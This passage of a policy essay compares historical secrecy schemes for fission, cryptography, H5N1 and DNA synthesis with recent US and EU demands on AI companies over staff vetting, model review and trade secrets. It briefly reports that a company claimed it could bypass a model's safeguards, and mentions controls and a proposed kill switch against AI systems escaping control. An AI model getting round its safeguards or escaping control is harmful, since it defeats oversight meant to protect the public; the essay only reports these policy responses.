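The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all publication on fission in the United States. It had no legal power, and the government took no part. Breit had two advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939. Germany was defeating France, and scientists in the warring countries had stopped publishing on fission, so an American who withheld results was much less likely to lose credit to a team in Paris. Breit also needed only a few editors to agree, rather than every laboratory, as Szilard had.

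The carbon figure may have been the most valuable secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon, and tried to build a reactor with deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. A published American figure might have made them check their result. Weart writes that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

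The silence also drew attention to the research it was meant to hide. According to the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals early in 1942 for responses to his own work on fission and found that American and British physicists had stopped writing about the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April. He was right, but Soviet spies had already reported on the British project in 1941.

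### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

In the 1970s, university researchers began to develop powerful new methods of encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, worried that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two early disputes over this research. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering society that papers at its symposium might violate arms-export law. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office withdrew the order within months, after protests.

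In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

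The group's 1981 plan was a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could refuse to take part, or take part and ignore the outcome.

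Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research was difficult to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real codes, and he feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency was probably seeing a good share of them, but Wallerstein gives no figure for authors who stayed out. MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, but it objected when the National Science Foundation wanted to make a similar review a condition of a grant. MIT did not want a contract requiring it to wait for permission, and the clause could have delayed publication by up to 60 days. The two sides negotiated different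 wording.

The NSA also had doubts, because journals reviewed papers at the same time as the agency and might publish a paper reporting a radical breakthrough before anyone could stop it. The low number of objections is therefore a poor measure of how much the scheme protected, since one such paper could do more damage than all the others together.

A dispute in 1989 tested the arrangement in a private laboratory. Ralph Merkle, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had designed encryption that ran quickly in software on ordinary computers, while most systems needed expensive equipment. Xerox showed his paper to government officials when it applied for an export licence for a program. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, but the agency said it had no record of reviewing it.

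Merkle had given the paper to colleagues for comment, and one of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, who distributed it over a network of more than 8,000 sites. Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, claimed that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. Xerox's vice-president for research said it was a business decision that had nothing to do with pressure from the agency. Both sides agree that no law stopped Xerox from publishing. If Gilmore was right, the NSA used its position as a customer to get something the voluntary scheme gave it no power to demand.

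Gilmore pointed out that the work was neither classified nor government-funded, and that Xerox had circulated the paper for months without conditions. Export rules exempted published work, so publishing the paper also made it legal to send abroad. Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox said it would not sue him. Merkle told the sites that had received the paper that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

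The agency said at the time that it approved about 93% of the papers it received. Many universities and corporate research departments cooperated, although some mathematicians refused on principle. The scheme never ended the mistrust, and the National Academies' report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the NSA's review of conference material among the practices that had provoked conflict with academic cryptographers.

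### The H5N1 influenza papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human infection. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams.

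The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee of experts, to assess the manuscripts. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In December 2011 the US health department passed this on as a non-binding recommendation, according to official statements in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013). The department also said the government was working on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

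CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Fouchier's team disagreed with the recommendation but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. Both journals delayed publication, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In January 2012, the authors and other H5N1 researchers went further than the request and suspended certain experiments for 60 days.

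The board reconsidered at the end of March, after the authors had revised their papers and presented further data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after scientific corrections. The majority now thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the details could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in animals and choose vaccines.

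The six dissenters concluded from the same data that Fouchier's altered viruses did appear to spread between ferrets and to be as dangerous as the original. They thought his paper could soon help someone cause harm, while existing surveillance was too slow to benefit much from it. The board therefore split over both what the experiments showed and how to weigh the risk.

The government still had no way to share the details selectively. In March, the board called for a system to do so, three months after the health department had said it was working on one, and noted that many of the unresolved questions were legal. If the journals had removed the details, health officials in countries where the virus was circulating might not have received them, and the board feared that this would damage international cooperation. It also said that reviewers should identify such risks early in a project,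 before a manuscript is ready.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad, so not all the restrictions he faced were voluntary. The journals had cooperated fully, but the result was a delay of about half a year.

### Companies that make DNA to order

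DNA synthesis companies make DNA to a customer's specification. Because a customer could order the genes of a dangerous virus, many companies check both the order and the buyer. This is closer to personnel screening than to publication review, since the companies decide who may receive something dangerous and don't restrict what researchers publish.

In 2009, several large producers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. The US health department issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. The consortium has estimated its members' share of world capacity at about 80%, which would leave about a fifth to companies that may not screen at all.

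Screening also costs money. Software can compare sequences cheaply, but a trained biologist has to examine the ambiguous matches. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steeply while biologists' salaries haven't, so screening takes up a growing share of the price. A company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner while still benefiting from other companies' caution. A buyer whom one company turns away can also try another.

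Even a company that screens may miss a disguised order. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple tricks to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They ordered from 38 companies, and 36 supplied the fragments. The consortium's market share therefore overstates how much protection the screening gives.

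The US government has tried to reward DNA makers that screen their orders. In 2024 the Biden administration adopted rules under which federally funded researchers would buy only from such companies. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. In its AI plan that July, his administration called for enforcement instead of relying on companies' own assurances. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every DNA maker in the United States to screen its orders.

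### Which conditions hold for AI companies

| | Few producers | Agreement on the danger | Trusted reviewer | No profit from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, 1939 | Yes | No | None | No |
| Uranium, 1940 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Cryptography | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly |
| H5N1 | Yes | At first | Partly | No |
| DNA synthesis | Partly | Mostly | Companies judge their own orders | No |
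| AI companies | Partly | No | No | Differs for companies and staff |

Only the uranium scheme of 1940 came close to meeting all four conditions, and it needed a world war to do so. The cryptographers and virologists cooperated even though their schemes did not meet all four, perhaps because reviewers asked for little. The NSA objected to very few papers, and the biosecurity board wanted changes to two.

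Few companies can train the most capable AI models, but many more people can produce an insight, including university researchers and developers who release their models openly. There are also far more papers to screen. By its own count, Google published over twice as many papers on responsible AI in one year as the whole field of cryptography did each year in the early 1980s. Wallerstein warned that cryptography was a poor guide to other fields because it was small, had an expert reviewer and produced few problem papers. An AI company has one of Breit's advantages, since it can stop its own employees' papers without persuading anyone else. But it can't stop a competitor's, and Joliot-Curie's refusal shows that restraint by the others achieves little once one capable group publishes.

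AI researchers disagree about how dangerous more capable models are, whereas American physicists had a specific weapon and a specific enemy in mind by 1940. Reviewers may also fail to recognise that a result is dangerous, as the Berkeley physicists did with their own, especially if its importance depends on work that another company has kept secret.

Nobody is well placed to review unpublished AI research. Breit could send a paper to other fission physicists, and the NSA used cryptography every day, but most people with the expertise to judge a new training method work for competitors. A company's own reviewers know the work but have a commercial interest in the decision, and a government agency would have to compete with the companies to hire experts. Even an expert reviewer might not be trusted, as the NSA found.

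The main difference between these earlier schemes and one for AI companies is profit. Physicists, cryptographers and virologists gained credit by publishing, so they gave up credit when they withheld a paper. An AI company often profits from keeping its methods secret, as with Google DeepMind's embargo, and would withhold many papers even if nobody thought them dangerous. High compliance with a voluntary scheme would therefore be weak evidence that the scheme had changed anything. In 1939, Szilard's friends also wanted the cooperating laboratories to keep exchanging results in private. Competing AI companies have little reason to do that, so when one withholds a method, it keeps the method from allies as well as enemies.

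Individual researchers have different interests from their employers, because they can gain credit by publishing or a higher salary by taking what they know to a rival. Some may leak work without any prospect of gain, as Gilmore did when he decided that Xerox had no good reason to suppress Merkle's paper. A company that cites security to protect a product may make such leaks more likely, because employees who see through one false justification have less reason to believe the next.

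## What have governments asked of AI companies?

Since 2023, governments have mostly asked AI companies to test their models, guard the models' weights or give officials early access. A few requests concern the people who build the models, but none of the main ones involves submitting research papers for review. Governments have rarely asked AI companies for anything as specific as what the NSA sought in the 1980s, when it invited cryptographers to send it their manuscripts.

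| Instrument | What it covers for staff | If a company refuses | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Detecting insider threats to model weights | No penalty | The text and the signatories |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Government help against insider threats | Nothing to refuse, since it directs agencies | The plan |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights | The company must show in another way that it obeys the AI Act | The text and the signatories |
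| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | No screening | No penalty, but possible disadvantages | The order, but not the framework that followed |
| US memorandum NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Government help with vetting | No stated penalty | The memorandum, but not its classified annex |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | A licence before foreign persons could use two models | Criminal and civil penalties | Parts that Anthropic and the press have described |
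| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | No reported screening | No legal penalty | The text, with little detail on how it works |

### Promises and advice before 2026

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The best-known was to test their systems before release. They also promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, to limit access to people whose jobs required it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats.

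Such a programme monitors people who already have access, so a company could keep the promise without screening new hires. The promise covered model weights but did not mention training methods. Each company judged for itself whether its programme was good enough, and no outsider had a right to inspect it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for broader protection. It recommended that defence, homeland-security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect American AI innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. "Innovations" can include training recipes as well as model weights. But the plan addressed the agencies and left them to decide what help to offer and when.

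The European Union has been more precise about whom a company should check. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for makers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. They also agree to train staff to recognise and report insider threats.

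The chapter doesn't specify what a background check must include, so it could be anything from a call to a former employer to the long disclosure packet in the SL5 scheme. Like the American promise, it leaves out researchers who know the methods but have no access to the weights.

The code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, requires makers of the most capable models to keep them adequately secure and sets significant penalties. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while those that refuse have to show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the staff checks. Meta refused the whole code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still secure any model the Act covers, but it has made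 no promise to the EU about background checks. Signatories describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most.

Britain has relied mainly on advice. Its security agencies publish *Trusted Research*, for universities and their industrial partners, and *Secure Innovation*, for young technology companies. *Secure Innovation* recommends screening people before hiring them. Both guides are public, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The guides cover sensitive technology in general, so an AI lab has to decide for itself which of its methods are sensitive.

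Britain does have a compulsory check, but it works through visas. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign students and researchers need a government certificate before they can work on certain sensitive subjects. Citizens of some allied countries are exempt. The scheme therefore depends first on nationality, unlike the EU code, which depends on a person's access inside the company.

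### The executive order of 2 June

Before June 2026, officials in the Trump administration floated banning foreign employees of American labs from using frontier models. Just Security, citing The Information, says industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June.

No draft of the ban is public, so it is unclear whether it would have covered every frontier model or only unreleased ones, and whether it would have exempted permanent residents. OpenAI appears to have been among the objectors. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff later in June that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which also relays reporting by The Information. Kwon was reassuring worried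 employees, so his message is better evidence that OpenAI took the threat seriously than that it persuaded anyone.

The order that Trump did sign, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns finished or nearly finished models. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together.

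The order mentions insider risk once, in the terms on which the government receives a model. Those terms are to include suitable protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders. These protections apply to the company's model while officials have it. The order does not provide for screening the company's own researchers.

The executive order could still lead to some screening indirectly. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider what staff they will need for classified evaluations, including people with security clearances. A company that joined the framework might therefore put a few employees through a full government background investigation, although the order does not call for this.

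The main disagreement was over the length of the review. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final order allowed 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as the industry's "latest victory". Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the victory minor because the rest of the order was largely the same as the draft.

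A company that stays out of the framework faces no penalty under the order, but Levi and colleagues warn that it may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner itself.

Trump also stated that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limited only what agencies could do under that section. The Commerce Department already had separate powers over exports, and it used them ten days later.

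### An offer of help with vetting

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed the first of these American documents to mention vetting AI company staff. This directive to the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about getting AI into government use faster. Under one paragraph, the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI.

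The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". They may also include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, joint security research, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The paragraph also specifically mentions malicious distillation from a model's outputs, a danger that staff vetting does not prevent.

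The memorandum's four words on vetting give almost no detail. Officials might search intelligence files that no company can see, or only advise a company on what to ask. The memorandum doesn't specify which employees they would check or whether a company could overrule them, and it gives a rejected employee no appeal. Because it uses the word "may", an agency could also set up a partnership without any vetting.

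A company that declines a partnership faces no stated penalty. However, another part of the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The policies that most directly affect suppliers concern whether the government can use and rely on the AI it buys. For instance, they prohibit any company from having the ability to switch off a system that the armed forces depend on. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the contract rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and describes the security partnerships as voluntary.

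Some of the companies that might refuse help with vetting are also defence suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum mentions agreements, announced in May 2026, under which eight AI companies would put their systems on the military's classified networks. Employees who work on those networks need security clearances, so the government already vets some AI company staff through its contracts. The partnerships could extend the government's help with vetting to researchers who do no classified work.

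The memorandum also calls for a "National Security Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside government, who would help with national-security problems as needed without being hired by the government. Crowell & Moring point out that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve would work, on what terms the government could draw on a company's people and proprietary knowledge, or whether companies that do business with the Pentagon would be expected to take part. Research know-how could therefore leave a company through the reserve, with the company's permission.

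### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On Friday 12 June, a week after the government offered help with vetting, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. This cut off Anthropic's foreign staff without vetting anyone. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter, reported in *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* that it threatened criminal and civil penalties.

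The deemed-export rule extended the requirement to foreign persons inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access to models that some of them had helped build. The company could not screen its users by nationality, and it shut off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

Accounts of the letter differ on whom it covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to "any foreign national", while Just Security uses the legal term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents. The difference would have determined whether employees with green cards could keep using the models at work.

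Licences would have been a slow remedy, because each application covers one foreign person. A lab with hundreds of foreign staff would need hundreds of applications to let them all use its best model.

The government and Anthropic disagree about the reasons for the letter, but neither account involves an employee leaking anything. The State of AI, drawing on several outlets, reports that another company had told officials it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had already asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Sacks claimed officials told Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the episode a misunderstanding, and said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

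On either account, officials wanted to contain a model with powerful hacking abilities. Foreign employees lost access only because officials used export law to do it. The letter would have done little to protect research insights. A foreign researcher who lost access to Mythos still knew how Anthropic had trained it, and the letter did nothing to stop an American researcher from selling the method.

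The restrictions lasted 18 days. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes a 30 June letter from Lutnick to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, saying that the models no longer needed a licence for export, "including deemed export", so foreign employees could use them again on the same terms as everyone else. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several steps, including proactively finding and addressing security problems.

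Those two letters settled the matter for only two models. Just Security notes that the department could do the same to a future model from any lab, and it urges the government to publish a general framework so that companies don't have to infer the rules from letters to a competitor. In July, PYMNTS, citing Politico, reported that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers because they feared coming under export controls themselves.

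Later in June, the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor. As reported, the request applied to customers and not to OpenAI's staff.

### A confidential framework

The framework that Trump ordered on 2 June was ready by the beginning of August, but it was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies don't have to release the results of a review or even reveal that they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

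What is known of the framework's contents was leaked to Axios by three people connected to the order. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises the leak. The framework covers closed models and exempts those that anyone can download. Companies host a model under review in a secure environment, and their own employees face limits on using it for the 30 days.

That last detail is the closest known thing in the framework to a restriction on staff. If the summary is accurate, the limit applies to employees of any nationality and ends with the review. A lab that uses its newest model to write code or run experiments could lose some research time. But the limit would do little to protect insights, because employees would still know what they knew about the model's design.

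Outsiders cannot rule out that the framework places other conditions on staff, such as clearances for anyone who handles a model during a review. An employee who lost access because of such a condition might struggle to learn whether the government or the company had imposed it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House, which Trump called "almost a constitution". The pact is 308 words long, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, and says that advanced labs should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that it was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a lot of freedom.

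The administration set deadlines for some of these promises on 3 December, when members of its AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce by that date how they will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance.

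"Internal controls" here means controls on AI systems, not checks on employees. The White House described controls that monitor whether models behave as intended and stop them from unexpectedly getting into other computer systems. The auditor's job is to monitor model safety. An auditor might notice that too many people can copy a model's weights, but none of the announced milestones requires anyone to check for this.

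By October Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. As director, Clayton has authority over agencies that could check AI researchers against intelligence records, and he is one of the officials responsible for the partnerships under NSPM-11. He is well placed to arrange vetting help, though neither role obliges a company to accept it.

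PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department that assesses AI, were reporting informally to a White House office. The arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence. Companies that share those concerns may be slower to give it unpublished research, just as some cryptographers refused to send the NSA their papers.

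### After the arrest at OpenAI

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan in October renewed the argument over foreign staff. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche described the case as an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" and called the theft of such technology a serious threat to national security. The Israeli outlet Ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI* reports that Clayton said the case showed why Trump's creation of the Force was so important. Neither Blanche nor Clayton announced a new rule for AI companies in these statements.

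Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, warned that weak federal oversight and foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," she told Fox News Digital, according to Mint. She said a spy could find out what a company was working on and who its partners were.

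Kremer is right that know-how can leak without the weights, and most government requests have not addressed this. But that doesn't mean the government should concentrate on foreign staff. A rule based on export law would have missed Alfozan himself, and one for everyone born abroad would have covered a large share of the industry's researchers but missed any American whom a foreign service had recruited.

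### Do the vetting partnerships exist?

NSPM-11's 120-day deadline for the partnerships passed on 3 October, six days before Alfozan's arrest. By early December there was no sign of a public announcement that any company had joined a partnership or that the government had begun to help vet AI researchers.

The silence is weak evidence either way. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish the partnerships, and a company might not want its staff, or a foreign intelligence service, to know that it had one. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national-security issues, though nothing public connects the annex to vetting. Alternatively, the agencies may have missed the deadline or begun with easier help, such as sharing threat intelligence. A company could reduce the uncertainty by disclosing that it had accepted help with vetting and roughly how many employees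 this affected, without naming anyone or describing the checks.

### What Congress has done

Congress has dealt with the security of AI companies mostly through defence bills. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill that would have required the Pentagon to set up a partnership with industry within 180 days. Mondaq's *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* describes the partnership's purpose as countering cyber and physical threats to advanced AI systems. The final act, which became law that December, required the Pentagon to write a security framework, covering risks such as insider threats, for the AI companies it contracts with. The framework applies through companies' defence contracts, so a lab with no defence work does not have to follow it.

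More recent proposals have been about models. In September 2026, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required AI companies to install a kill switch for systems that escape control, arguing against regulating a whole industry this way. A House Republican introduced a bill that summer to make companies report serious safety incidents. Neither bill would have required labs to screen their researchers. Congress also does not appear to have passed the narrow override of California's background-check law that Khawam and Schnabel proposed. Without that override, companies would still have to follow the California law when they commission their own investigative reports, even if the government starts to help with vetting.

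## Why would a company take part?

A company with no legal duty to screen its researchers will do so only if it expects to gain more than it spends. Companies have openly told the government what they want in return for cooperating on security, but there is much less evidence that any of them has started screening researchers to get it.

### Keeping a trade secret

A company that wants legal protection for an unpublished training method usually has to treat it as a trade secret, because a patent would make the method public. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others do not know it, and if its owner "has taken reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A company that lets everyone see a method may therefore be unable to sue someone who steals it.

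The Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived guide for prosecutors, explains which measures to protect a trade secret count as reasonable. They need not be perfect, but they should match the secret's value. They can include telling employees that a secret exists, sharing it only with people who need it, having staff sign confidentiality agreements and locking up documents. If any low-level employee of a very large company could get the information, it might not qualify as a trade secret. An employee can also destroy the protection by disclosing the secret at a conference or in writing, even by accident.

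These rules reward compartments and publication review, but they give a company much less reason to run background checks. Neither the guide's examples nor the list of Google's precautions in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding includes any. Google had guards, cameras, two-factor logins, software that logged file transfers, and automatic limits on network access for staff travelling to countries such as China. It trained its employees, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and restricted the secrets to people whose jobs related to them. According to Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict* (2026), a law firm's account of the trial, the court considered these measures reasonable, although Ding had copied files for almost a year without Google noticing. A company can apparently meet the legal standard without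 asking anyone about their debts or foreign contacts.

Trade secret law also offers a company little protection once a researcher leaves. It allows rivals to discover a method independently or work it out from a product, and it does not cover an employee's general skills and experience. Facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States. But the former employer has to show that someone took or used a particular secret.

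Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets in 2025, after eight of its employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI had already sued one of them, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok model. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend its complaint. She held that asking recruits about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft. A rival can therefore learn a good deal in job interviews without breaking the law.

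Even a successful prosecution may recover very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the spread of an insight could erase an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build. Ding has to pay just over $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today (2026). Nobody has shown that his theft cost Google its lead, but if a company did lose its lead this way, the employee would be unlikely to be able to repay the loss.

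Even so, companies are suing over trade secrets more often. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports that lawyers attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other legal protection for AI technology. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and OpenAI sued Apple in November. *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI accuses Apple of obtaining confidential information by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. OpenAI also says that 400 Apple employees have moved to it and that Apple is trying to stop more from leaving. The dispute is about consumer devices, and both sides' claims are still allegations, but it shows that these companies will spend money to protect what their staff know. However, a company that relies on lawsuits may see less need to screen.

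### Intelligence about threats

A company can check a researcher's employment history, but it usually cannot tell that a friendly investor or recruiter works for a foreign intelligence service, while a government sometimes can. In early 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, Anthropic and OpenAI both requested this kind of information.

Anthropic (2025) asked for classified and unclassified channels between AI labs and the intelligence agencies, similar to the centres through which power companies and banks already share warnings. It also asked the government to issue security clearances to industry staff more quickly. Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership in which companies would receive classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage.

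A lab that wants to receive classified warnings needs someone with a clearance to read them. This gives it a reason to put at least a few employees through government vetting, but not to screen its research staff in general. Neither company's proposals for working with the intelligence agencies included help with checks on ordinary researchers, so the offer of vetting help in NSPM-11 went beyond what they had publicly requested.

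The government did take up some of their other ideas. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan's attention to security coordination and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. Anthropic has an interest in claiming influence, but the plan's advice on security did resemble its suggestions.

A lab may also want a working relationship with the agencies before it urgently needs one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might eventually need the top two security levels to start planning now for the parts that take longest, including personnel security. If only the government can carry out the deepest checks, a company that has never worked with it could wait a long time to get them done.

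### Government contracts

Anthropic asked the government to reward better security through purchasing rules requiring stronger protection for AI systems that federal agencies use. This would suit a company that already spends heavily on security, since complying would cost it less than it would cost its competitors. Lehane proposed that companies in the voluntary partnership get "glide paths" to government contracts, including national-security work, and strong protection for any information they shared.

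Contracts have already led some companies to accept government clearances for employees who work on the military's classified networks. Crowell & Moring expect agencies to turn the general principles of NSPM-11 into further contract requirements. But those principles are mostly about products, so a company could satisfy them without screening the researchers who design its next model.

### Investors, insurers and reputation

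Investors could lose money if a rival obtains a method that made their company valuable. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe in their annual reports how they manage serious cybersecurity risks, which gives investors a starting point for questions. The rule does not require companies to screen their researchers.

Insurers probably have less reason to insist on screening. A cyber-insurance policy typically pays for investigating a breach and dealing with legal claims, but it often excludes the value of a lost trade secret, in which case the insurer gains little by preventing that loss. No AI company appears to have said publicly that an investor or insurer made it screen researchers, so for now this incentive is mostly a guess.

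Every lab wants a good reputation, but visible measures make one easier to earn. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argues that labs could avoid public anger by letting the government test powerful models before release. The public can see that a company has submitted a model, and if the company doesn't submit one, the public may later see what went wrong. Staff screening is mostly invisible, and a company that describes its checks in detail helps spies prepare for them. Concern for reputation may therefore lead a company to sign a public promise about insider threats without leading it to spend much on keeping that promise. An outside auditor would help by confirming that the checks exist without describing them.

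### The hope of avoiding compulsory rules

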